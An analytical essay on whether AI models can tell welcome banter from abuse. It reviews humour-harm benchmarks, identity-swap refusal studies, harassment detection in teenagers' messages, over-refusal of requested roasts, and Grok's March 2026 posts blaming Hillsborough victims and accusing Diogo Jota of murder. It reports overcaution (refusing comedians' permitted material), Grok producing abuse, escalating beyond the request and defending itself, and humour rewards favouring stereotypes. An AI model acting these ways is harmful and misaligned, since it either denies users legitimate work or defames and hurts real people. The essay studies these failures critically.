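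This reply works for jokes about groups, but it is much weaker for a joke about one person. Alan can say whether he minded, and disagreement among people with hearing aids is a reason to ask him instead of inferring his answer from theirs. The panel's answers can still be evidence of whether his reaction was reasonable, which British tribunals also consider, and they can help when nobody can ask Alan, for example because the party is a surprise. But if he has already told his friends that he is tired of jokes about his hearing, the fact that four strangers with hearing aids found this one harmless doesn't make it welcome.

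## Can models tell banter from abuse?

Suppose people send the message "Nobody would notice if you stopped turning up" 100 times, 70 times to a friend who enjoys the joke and 30 times to someone who doesn't want it. A model given only the words has the same input every time, so it has to give the same label every time. It will be wrong 70 times if that label is abuse and 30 times if it is banter, and no amount of training can get the errors below 30.

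Guessing doesn't reduce errors. A model that flags a random fraction r of these messages makes 70r + 30(1 − r) = 30 + 40r errors on average, which is lowest when it flags none of them.

The same reasoning applies to every wording. Let P(x) be the share of all messages that have the wording x, and let h(x) be the share of those messages that are abuse. Any rule based on text alone must be wrong about at least the smaller of h(x) and 1 − h(x), so its lowest possible error rate E over all messages is:

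E = Σ P(x) · min(h(x), 1 − h(x))

Rude wordings that friends and bullies both use often add the most to this sum, while a wording that is always friendly or always abusive adds nothing.

Social context can lower the minimum number of errors. Suppose the model's input also shows whether the target has ever teased the sender. The target has done so for 60 of the 70 welcome messages and five of the 30 unwelcome ones. For those 65 messages, the best answer is "banter", which is wrong five times. For the other 35, the best answer is "abuse", which is wrong ten times. The minimum therefore falls from 30 errors to 15. In the formula, the wording x becomes a pair (x, c), where c is the context.

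More context never raises this minimum number of errors, but lowers it only if it changes the best answer for some of the messages. Suppose the model also knows when each message was sent, and ten of the 50 messages sent before noon are unwelcome, as are 20 of the 50 sent later. "Banter" is still the better answer for both groups, so the minimum is still 30.

Some errors also matter more than others. If missing an unwelcome message is five times as bad as flagging a welcome one, missing all 30 unwelcome messages is as bad as wrongly flagging 150 welcome ones. Flagging all 100 messages would wrongly flag only 70, so a platform might reasonably do that. It would have perfect recall, but it would wrongly flag all the banter between friends.

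Most tests of models can't reveal this limit because they contain each wording once, with one label. A model could match every label in such a test and still be wrong about 30 of the 100 messages people send.

### Labels that depend on the theme

In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 images and 1,202 short videos. The written jokes and images are in English or Arabic, and some of the videos need no language. Seven annotators labelled every item as safe or harmful, and marked harmful items as explicit or implicit. Implicit harm takes some reasoning or cultural knowledge to recognise. The researchers kept the majority label, then asked models whether each joke was harmful.

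The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last column is the accuracy of a program that always gives the more common label.

| Jokes | Accuracy | Implicit harm caught | Explicit harm caught | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 90.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 54% |
| Arabic text | 83.4% | 71.9% | 85.6% | 55% |
| English memes | 74.7% | 49.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
| Arabic memes | 60.6% | 42.0% | 47.4% | 67% |

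GPT-5.2 did well on written English jokes but missed half of the implicit harm in English memes. It did worse on Arabic memes than a program that labeled every meme harmful. Newer models were not always better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 10.5% of the implicit harm in English memes, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 33.7%.

High recall can also be misleading. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, caught more of the harm in Arabic text than any other model tested (92.0% of implicit and 98.3% of explicit harm), but its accuracy was only 55.8%. These figures imply that it also flagged about three quarters of the safe jokes.

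The meaning of the scores depends on what counts as harmful, which Sharshar and colleagues describe in two ways. In one description, a harmful joke uses a sensitive theme, such as violence, race, sex, disability or religion, to demean or target someone. Under the broader annotation guideline, a joke is harmful if it includes a sensitive theme that could cause discomfort, and safe only if it is "strictly devoid" of such themes. In one printed example, labeled harmful and explicit, a student takes Viagra before an exam because a professor said to study hard. The joke is about sex but demeans nobody, so it is harmful only under the broader guideline.

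Under the broader version, a welcome roast could count as harmful. Suppose a man who has lost a leg asks his friends for jokes about it, and one of them says he has halved his chances of putting his foot in it. The joke would count as harmful because it mentions a disability, even though he asked for it. The message "Nobody would notice if you stopped turning up" mentions none of the listed themes, so it would count as safe even if an office worker were sending it to an unwilling colleague for the third time.

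The broad guideline may also help explain why the annotators agreed so well. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a written joke was harmful was 0.88, compared with 0.518 for ratings of offence in HaHackathon. The two projects asked different questions, but people probably agree more easily on whether a joke mentions disability than on how offensive it is. All seven annotators were native Arabic speakers and five lived in the Middle East or North Africa, so their labels for the English jokes may not match those of people in Leeds or Chicago.

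A high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a model has learned the line between roasting and abuse, because the data don't include who told each joke to whom or whether the target welcomed it. A high score is still useful to a company that wants to keep certain themes out of a children's app.

### Swapping the speaker and the target

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) did tell models who was joking with whom. They swapped the two people and kept everything else the same, so any consistent change in the answers had to come from the swap. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. Newer models have since superseded all five.

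In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models to write jokes. They wrote 80 request templates, such as one for a joke that one kind of person would tell to attack another for being lazy. Half were openly malicious, and half asked for something light-hearted or harmless. The researchers filled each template with 121 combinations of speaker and target, drawn from 33 identities, which made 48,400 requests across the five models. Another 13,200 requests named a target but no speaker. GPT-4o judged whether each answer fulfilled the request, and it agreed with a human annotator on 96.9% of a sample of 1,540 answers.

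The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the request as described than the same request with the two people swapped. Each row shows the pair with the widest gaps in its category.

| Speaker and target | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person jokes about poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person jokes about physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
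| White person jokes about Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Software engineer jokes about janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Teenager jokes about senior citizen | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

A gap of 67.5 points is 54 of the 80 requests. Grok's gaps were mostly small, but that alone doesn't show that it's fairer, since a model that refuses almost nothing will also have small gaps.

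The models were more lenient when people joked about their own group. GPT-4o's refusal rate for jokes about fat people was 45 percentage points lower when the speaker was fat than when no speaker was specified. Studies by Thai and colleagues found that people also give members of a group more freedom to joke about it. Claude gave White and wealthy speakers this freedom too, so its leniency wasn't limited to groups with less power.

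The second experiment kept the jokes the same but varied who told them to whom. Each model read that one person had told another a joke, then chose whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. For jokes that mentioned no group, the models still chose malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person told them to a physically disabled person, and 21.4% of the time when the disabled person told them.

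Other jokes mocked a group that neither person belonged to. The models labeled the intent malicious 73.1% of the time when a White speaker told a Black listener jokes about Chinese people, but 44.3% of the time when the races were reversed. The jokes demean Chinese people equally in both cases. The speaker's motive might differ, but the only evidence about it was the race of the speaker and listener. "Uncertain" would have been a sensible answer, but the models rarely gave it.

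The third experiment also varied the relationship between the two people. They were friends at dinner, or a boss and a subordinate at lunch, or had no stated relationship. Each model replied to the joke as the listener, and GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5 how well the listener took it. The next table averages the five models' scores for people described by a single trait. "Privileged" here means male, White or rich, and "marginalised" means female, Black or poor.

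| Relationship | Privileged speaker, marginalised listener | Marginalised speaker, privileged listener |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Boss to subordinate | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Subordinate to boss | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| None stated | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The imagined listeners took jokes best from friends, which is encouraging. They took them worst from subordinates. That is odd if the models were sensitive to power at work, because the boss is the one who can threaten someone's job.

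However, the scores measure the reactions of imaginary people, not harm. A boss is free to answer a joke coldly, while a subordinate may feel obliged to laugh, so the models may have written realistic replies. If GPT-4o then scored an obliging laugh as acceptance, it made the same mistake as an annotator who takes a target's laughter as proof that the joke was welcome. Some replies were also out of character. In one printed example, the model was supposed to play a listener with a long list of traits, but it replied as a chatbot, refusing to repeat offensive jokes.

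These results could reflect sensitivity to power or just reliance on identity words. The refusals mostly follow the rule against punching down, for wealth and occupation as well as race. In a follow-up test, Claude was generally kinder to female speakers, but it still judged wealthy women who joked to poor men more harshly than poor men who joked to wealthy women, so it was not simply favouring one sex.

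The jokes about Chinese people are hard to explain this way, since the power difference between speaker and listener has little to do with what the joke says about a third group. The boss condition doesn't support this explanation either. Reliance on identity words better explains most of the results. The models had learned which groups people tend to regard as vulnerable, but showed little sign of working out who could hurt whom in a particular conversation. A model that relies on identity words would probably overlook Farah's power over Colin's contract.

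Kim and colleagues want models to refuse malicious requests in both directions, allow harmless jokes that mention a group, and ask for more information when they lack it. They don't recommend treating every speaker identically, since the same words can mean different things from different people. This is a good standard, though it would rule out some harsh satire of the rich. It also suggests that part of each refusal gap comes from models helping with attacks they should have refused, not only from too much caution about the reverse.

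### Harassment in private messages

A real conversation gives a model much more context than two identity words. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) used 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 people aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. Two annotators labelled each message in a sample after reading the ten messages before it, and a third settled disagreements. After the researchers removed the donors' own messages and a few used as examples, 7,525 messages remained, of which 40 were harassment.

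The first two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but harassment was so rare that they would have agreed about 96.8% of the time by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, their agreement was only 0.112. The final labels are therefore uncertain for messages that might be harassment.

The detector used Llama 4 Scout, a language model from Meta, in two passes. On the first pass, the model read a message along with the 50 before it and classified the message as harassment or not. If it flagged the message, it checked it again with more cautious instructions, which reduced the false alarms from 156 to 109.

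| Detector | Harassing messages caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 7,485 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, two passes | 24 | 109 |
| Toxic-bert, a standard toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 |
| Thirty classifiers voting together | 16 | 82 |

Llama's accuracy was 98.3%, but a program that called every message harmless would have scored 99.5%. Llama flagged only 1.5% of the harmless messages, but there were so many of these that fewer than one in five flagged messages was harassment. A platform that sent a warning for each flag would mostly warn people who had done nothing wrong. Llama's true performance is probably somewhat worse, because the researchers revised their instructions to it dozens of times while checking the results on these same labelled messages.

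They attribute Llama's advantage partly to context, which is plausible. But Llama is also far larger than toxic-bert, and they don't report testing Llama without the earlier messages. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) isolates the effect of context better by having a model rate each online comment with and without the comment it replies to.

The instructions also tell Llama to ignore much of what the context could reveal. They say that passive-aggressive messages are not harassment and that emojis alone almost never are. On the second pass, the model must not "overthink" tone, sarcasm or manipulation, or use the word "imply" in its reasoning. The instructions classify any message that contains apparently harmful words aimed at someone as "definitely online harassment".

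These instructions are a sensible way to reduce false alarms, since a model that looks for hidden meanings in teenagers' messages will find many that aren't there. But they push the model back towards judging the words. It would classify two friends who greet each other with an obscene insult as harassing each other, and would probably miss the former boyfriend who writes "Lovely loaf again" from a new account. One of the messages the detector missed described loathing a person for years but used no abusive words.

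The definition used for the labels also covers attacks on people outside the conversation. In two of the three correct detections that Lu and colleagues print, the message insults someone other than its recipient. Telling a friend that an absent girl is fake may be unkind, but it doesn't attack the friend, and the girl may never hear about it. A detector meant to help someone who is being harassed should treat such gossip differently from an insult sent to that person.

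Nobody asked the teenagers who received the messages whether they felt harassed. The 24 detections are therefore cases in which Llama's label matched the outside annotators' label, and some of the 109 messages counted as false alarms may have hurt the teenagers who received them.

### When polite words hide hostility

"Lovely loaf again" uses kind words to say something unkind, which is the reverse of banter. Linguists call this mock politeness, and two groups tested whether models recognise it in Chinese.

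*The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) tested whether six models could sort 100 short dialogues into politeness, impoliteness and mock politeness. With only basic instructions, the models got between 72% and 86% right. They had little trouble with open rudeness. The researchers analysed the errors of one model, Kimi, whose typical mistake was to take mock politeness for real politeness. Adding definitions raised the accuracy of three models, lowered that of two and left one unchanged. The test was small, so a difference of three points is only three dialogues. About 40 of the dialogues were simulated, and language models had written many of those.

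*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, with 1,592 questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama set among an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort tells a pregnant rival how blessed she is to have conceived within a few days. Everyone knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment raises the question of who the father is. The Empress understands this, but another consort takes the remark as praise.

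The correct answers come from 47 hours of commentary by an analyst of the series. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from late 2026, scored highest overall of 34 models, at 73.5%. It correctly classified 89.6% of remarks as polite, mock polite or openly rude, but scored 58.4% on describing how each listener would react. Jokes at a roast or in a group chat create the same difficulty, since a model may recognise a barb without knowing which listeners will notice it.

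This study also measured the effect of context. Showing the full scene raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model from Google, by 3.7 points. Adding an excerpt from the analyst's commentary raised it from 65.7% to 85.2%. The excerpt explains what the speaker meant, so it nearly gives the answer away, but the difference suggests the model often had the relevant dialogue and still drew the wrong conclusion. All three models in this part of the study did worse when given definitions of mock politeness, which is a reason not to rely on the improvements Zhang and colleagues found.

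Good scores on these tests don't show that a model can recognise banter. Both tests use the same three categories, and none is for rude words with a friendly meaning. A model would have to label Dan's joke about the chisel as either rude or polite. The correct answers also depend on outsiders' interpretations, and the people in the larger test are fictional, so nobody could ask them how they felt.

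### What the target could tell a model

There are few, if any, published tests of late-2026 models on banter between real friends that use the friends' own judgments as the correct answers. Public datasets that record both how two people know each other and how the target took a particular joke seem equally scarce. Private conversations are hard to collect, partly because they always include someone else's messages.

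For *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), people aged 13 to 21 uploaded their own Instagram messages and flagged interactions that had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. These flags are much closer to the target's view than a stranger's label. But participants needed at least two such conversations to take part, so the data can't show how common they are. Discomfort can also come from things other than harassment, such as an unwanted sexual advance or a friend's alarming confession. If a joke wasn't flagged, the person may have welcomed it or may have forgotten it.

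The Instagram Data Donation project, which recruited young people under similar conditions, collected more than seven million messages in 32,055 conversations from 195 accounts, according to *Unfiltered* (2025). For banter, researchers would also need to ask the recipients about the jokes they enjoyed. Otherwise a model would be trained only on the cases that went wrong and could learn that every insult is a warning sign.

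Even a complete record of someone's messages may not reveal how they felt. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the Instagram archives of 80 adolescents, about 2.41 million messages in total, and had them predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires about their lives. The models did better on things that leave visible traces, such as discrimination or unpleasant treatment by peers, than on feelings, such as whether the person felt supported.

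The researchers also examined 204 of the models' written explanations. The models often treated a supportive message as evidence that the recipient felt supported, even when the recipient's own answers indicated otherwise. Some predictions were close to the true scores but barely distinguished one teenager from another, as they would if a model gave everyone roughly the average score.

The questionnaires asked about experiences in general, not particular jokes, so the study doesn't measure how well a model would judge banter. But a model with years of Priya's messages could make the same mistake by treating her habit of joining in as evidence that she enjoys it.

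## What happens when a model writes the roast?

A model that writes a roast has to guess how people will take a joke nobody has heard yet. It can fail by refusing to write insults the target would have enjoyed, or by writing abuse because someone asked for it. Developers who make a model more or less cautious overall to correct one failure risk causing the other.

### Refusing a welcome roast

Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models contains an early example of needless refusal. The developers varied the amount of safety data (examples of how to answer risky requests) used in training. The model helped with a comedy roast when trained on little of this data, but lectured the user or refused when trained on more. A request for a roast looks a lot like a request for abuse, so a model that learns to refuse abuse can easily learn to refuse roasts too.

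Professional comedians had similar trouble. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes three-hour workshops with 20 comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten met at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten took part online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled out surveys, and then joined a group discussion. They gave the chatbots an average score of 54.6 on a scale of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

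Many of the participants found the jokes bland. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Others could not get any sexual, dark or offensive material. A comedian whose work has dark moments said the chatbot seemed to treat them as a sign of suicide risk and stopped helping. Another wrote a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about "a respectful and inclusive environment", although a different participant did get a monologue from a white man's point of view.

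Several comedians said they would rather moderate the material themselves. One explained that writers often start with offensive material and then work out what is wrong with it, but the chatbots' moderation prevented this. The argument is good when only the comedian sees the draft and decides what reaches an audience, but much weaker when a chatbot publishes its answer immediately.

The workshops can't show how common these problems were. Mirowski and colleagues had expected complaints about blandness and censorship, and they asked about both in the discussions. Fewer refusals wouldn't have fixed everything. One comedian thought the chatbot had no perspective, so it couldn't punch up or down. Another pointed out that a joke that works in Los Angeles may fail in Raleigh, and a chatbot can't account for that unless someone tells it where the comedian is performing.

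These chatbots are now old. OpenAI currently instructs its models to roast users who ask for it, but the instruction alone isn't evidence of how often they comply. No published test seems to have tried the Llama 2 request on the leading models of late 2026. More recently, Kim and colleagues found that refusals still depended heavily on the identities named in a request, which suggests that developers had made models more selective without always making them better at choosing which requests to refuse.

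### Grok's football posts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network. In early March 2026, users began asking it for "vulgar", unrestrained posts. Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026) describes two requests from the weekend of 7 and 8 March. One user asked for a vulgar post about Liverpool fans and the disasters at Hillsborough and at Heysel stadium in Brussels. Grok's answer blamed the fans for the Hillsborough crush.

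The other user asked Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota". Jota, a Liverpool forward, had died with his brother, André Silva, in a car crash in July 2025. Grok's answer accused Jota of murdering his brother.

Other clubs' supporters were targets too. Harris (2026) reports in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, for Sky News, that when an account with Celtic branding asked for a vulgar post about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at their own stadium. He also describes posts full of racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. According to Sky Sports' article of the same title, Liverpool and Manchester United both complained to X. United complained about posts on the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight of the club's players.

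Grok had repeated an accusation about Hillsborough that the new inquests rejected in 2016, when the jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. On 8 March the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". It added that, under the Online Safety Act, AI services must prevent illegal material if they let users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking that law.

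X took some of the posts down later that Sunday, according to Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle*. But Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported on Monday that others were still visible. The same day, members of Parliament questioned Wifredo Fernández, who works on government affairs for X. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), he acknowledged "some unacceptable generated responses" and said that X had acted on the posts and its engineers were investigating to stop it happening again.

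Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026) describes a similar case from the next day, 10 March, when an X user asked Grok in German for a vulgar roast of Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister. Grok swore about the minister and her work, then offered to write something more extreme or to target someone else.

Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult. Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok’s Sexist Outburst* reports that she filed it against "persons unknown" because nobody could identify the user beyond an online name, and that she also asked prosecutors to assess whether X was responsible. Prosecutors in Bern have opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*.

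In Britain the outcome is less clear. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Grok* (2026) records that a minister told Parliament on 20 April that enforcement was a matter for Ofcom alone. In October Ofcom warned X that it still had serious concerns about how well the platform removed illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The warning wasn't specifically about the football posts, and Ofcom doesn't appear to have announced a penalty for them.

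### Why these were not roasts

The users who requested the posts had agreed to them, but the posts were about other people. Jota and the Hillsborough victims could not consent, and nobody asked their families. The guest of honour at a roast has agreed to take part and gets to answer back, but calling a request a "roast" doesn't mean its target has agreed or can reply.

The bereaved families also had little power to respond. Two of the world's best-known football clubs complained, and some posts were still online the next day, so a family complaining alone might have waited longer. Keller-Sutter's case is more complicated because she holds public office. People can mock her budget without her permission, but that freedom doesn't extend to sexist insults.

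Shared context doesn't excuse Grok's posts either. Two colleagues who support rival clubs may know which insults the other enjoys, but Grok published its posts where anyone could read them, including people who had lost relatives. Jota had died only eight months earlier. The Munich air disaster was 68 years earlier, but Manchester United still complained, so the time since a death would have been a poor guide to whether a joke about it would offend.

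The accusations were also the wrong material for a roast. Anderson's kind of roast joke is too ridiculous to believe, but the accusation about Hillsborough was old, and some readers might well have believed it. According to Inside World Football, Ian Byrne, a member of Parliament who was at Hillsborough in 1989, told reporters that the platform could "perpetuate lies and smears".

Unlike most of the hard cases, these requests contained nearly everything a model needed to respond correctly. The users named the disasters, the dead footballer and the tone they wanted. Grok did not need information about anyone's friendships or private jokes to identify this as abuse.

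When people objected, Grok generated replies defending the posts. According to one, they were "vulgar football banter" and not hate speech under UK law, because football fans aren't a protected group. Harris points out that British prosecutors have been taking fans to court for chants mocking the Hillsborough disaster. In any case, the families had not been trading insults with anyone. Grok also generated a reply that blamed the users' prompts and included the line "No initiation of harm on my end." A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is not a reliable guide to its developer's policy, and X's representative had called the responses unacceptable.

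Reason, an American magazine, makes a better version of this argument. It says that Grok is merely a tool, that users asked for the posts, and that people should be free to publish tasteless jokes without government interference. The users do deserve blame, and someone could consistently think the posts were abusive and still oppose fining X for them. But xAI decides which requests Grok fulfils. Harris found that some requests for "vulgar" comments got no answer, which may mean that xAI had blocked certain wording. And a tool that offers its user a more extreme insult is going beyond what the user asked for.

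### When the funniest joke wins

A model can also become more abusive without anyone asking it to, if its developers reward it for being funny. Suppose that one in three of a model's jokes relies on a stereotype. The model writes two jokes for each request, and a reward model picks the funnier one. When exactly one of them relies on a stereotype, the reward model picks that joke 60% of the time. If p is the share of stereotyped jokes at the start, the share among the winners is:

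p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers cases where both jokes rely on a stereotype, and the second covers cases where only one does. With p at one third, the result is about 38%. If the developers train the model to write jokes like the winners and repeat the process four more times, the share rises to about 57%. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a mild preference can build up.

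In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic humour scores have a preference of this kind. They used a program to find stereotyped jokes in a large collection from Reddit. They removed the punchlines, discarded any openings that themselves contained a stereotype, and sampled 10,000 of the rest. Six open models, from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, wrote five new endings for each opening. The models also wrote endings in the style of 50 famous comedians, such as Robin Williams and Bob Hope.

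A program trained to predict Reddit votes then scored how funny the jokes were. According to the paper's summary, stereotyped or toxic jokes scored 10 to 21% higher. In the detailed results, however, the average increase across the six models was about 7% for stereotypes and 6% for toxicity. Only individual models had increases of 10 or 20%.

The researchers measured stereotypes and toxicity twice, once with programs built for the purpose and once by asking a general language model. The table shows the share of jokes each method flagged, averaged over the six models.

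| What the researchers measured | Ordinary request | Comedian's style |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, specialised program | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotyped, language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic, specialised program | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

One method classified about 71% of the jokes as toxic and the other about 35%, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many were abusive. The finding that the comedian's style increased toxicity is better supported, because both methods measured an increase of nearly five percentage points. The effect on stereotypes is less certain, because the language model measured an increase of less than one point.

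The high rates also partly reflect the choice of openings, which all came from jokes that originally had a stereotyped element. An opening can lead towards a stereotype without containing one. Ordinary requests for jokes would probably produce fewer stereotypes. The study tested jokes with a set-up and a punchline, not roasts of named people.

Dogra and colleagues asked two of the models to complete the jokes "without being offensive", which helped only a little. The share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61% to 52% for one model and from 61% to 44% for the other. The share of toxic jokes fell by no more than two percentage points.

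It is less clear that people rate jokes the way the programs do. Human annotators in HaHackathon found offensive jokes slightly less funny. Dogra and colleagues suggest that their humour score may reflect the preferences of Reddit's users. They also looked at satirical headlines written by three older models and rated by people. Among GPT-4's headlines, 20.5% of those that people found funny were stereotyped, compared with 9.1% of the rest, but these percentages appear to represent only eight of 39 headlines and five of 55. The toxicity results from this test mean very little, because the language model that judged toxicity also called about 82% of the original, serious headlines toxic.

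There is no evidence that this process caused Grok's football posts, which users had asked to be vulgar. But the study gives developers a good reason not to train a model on funniness alone. Dogra and colleagues recommend scoring humour and harm separately and balancing the two. That would help only if the harm score considered who the joke was about. A penalty for toxic wording would also penalise roasts that people had requested of themselves, and could bring back the refusals that annoyed the comedians in Edinburgh.

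### Roast me, my friend or a stranger

A user who asks for a roast may want jokes about themselves, about a friend who will read them, or about a stranger. The model has different options in each case.

| Request | What the model can ask | What it can infer | What it can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Roast me" | How harsh to be, and what to avoid | Welcome subjects, from the facts the user offers | Jokes that would hurt someone else in the user's life |
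| "Roast my friend, who will read this" | What the friend jokes about, what is off limits, and who else will read it | Affection or hostility, from the details the user chooses | Particular subjects, while still writing the roast |
| "Roast this stranger" | Who the person is, and where the joke will appear | Whether the joke is about the person's use of public power | Insults about private people, or about a public figure's body or bereavement |

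When users ask for a roast of themselves, questions often do more harm than good because they delay the joke and can spoil the surprise. The target is in the conversation and can object, so the model can start with something fairly mild and let the user ask for something harsher. If a man says he owns four guitars and knows three chords, the model can joke about that without first asking him to list his insecurities.

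If the same man has spent the evening describing himself as worthless, the model should ask how he is before it writes the roast. A question would also have been a better response to the comedian with dark material, who could have explained that it was for a show.

The user may also lie about who the target is, for example by uploading a classmate's photograph and writing "roast me". RoastMe deals with this by requiring a sign in the picture. A chatbot could ask for one too, but that would inconvenience honest users. It could instead base the roast on the user's own description and avoid insults about the face in the photograph, which would make the trick less rewarding.

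There seems to be little or no research on how people feel after a chatbot has roasted them at their own request. The insults may hurt less than a friend's because people don't need to worry about the chatbot's opinion of them, but they may hurt more if the chatbot uses something the person told it in confidence months earlier. Until someone asks these users, developers are guessing how the roasts affect them. A user's return for another roast is only weak evidence that the first one was harmless.

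Questions are most useful when the user wants a roast of a friend, because the user knows things about the friend that the model can't. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for a birthday roast of a friend. If the model writes immediately, 50 of the friends get a joke that really hurts them. If it first asks what is off limits, it prevents 30 of those jokes, but 100 users lose patience and leave. Asking is then worthwhile if one hurtful joke is more than about 3.3 times (100/30) as bad as one abandoned roast. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure how many users leave and ask some of the friends how they felt.

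The model can write a first draft and ask its question underneath, so the user gets something to read straight away. Suppose a user wants a roast of Marek, who is turning forty, has dropped out of three marathons, and lost his mother in the spring. The model could write that Marek has run two thirds of a marathon three times, which he counts as two marathons. It could then ask whether he jokes about anything else, and leave out his mother's death unless the user can explain why he would want it mentioned.

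The model can't fully rely on the answers to such questions. The user can describe Marek's sense of humour but can't consent for him and, like other teasers, may think the jokes are kinder than he will. A user who wants to humiliate Marek can also claim that he loves being roasted. The model can still notice if the user rejects every affectionate line and keeps asking for more jokes about the divorce.

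When a user wants to roast a stranger, asking whether the stranger consents achieves very little, because the user usually can't give a useful answer and can easily lie. It is more useful for the model to ask who the person is and what the joke is for, or to work this out from the request. If the stranger is a finance minister, the model can write a harsh roast of the budget without asking anything, and leave out sexual insults even if the user requests them. If the user has photographed a woman asleep on a train, the model can decline to insult her and offer a joke about the train instead.
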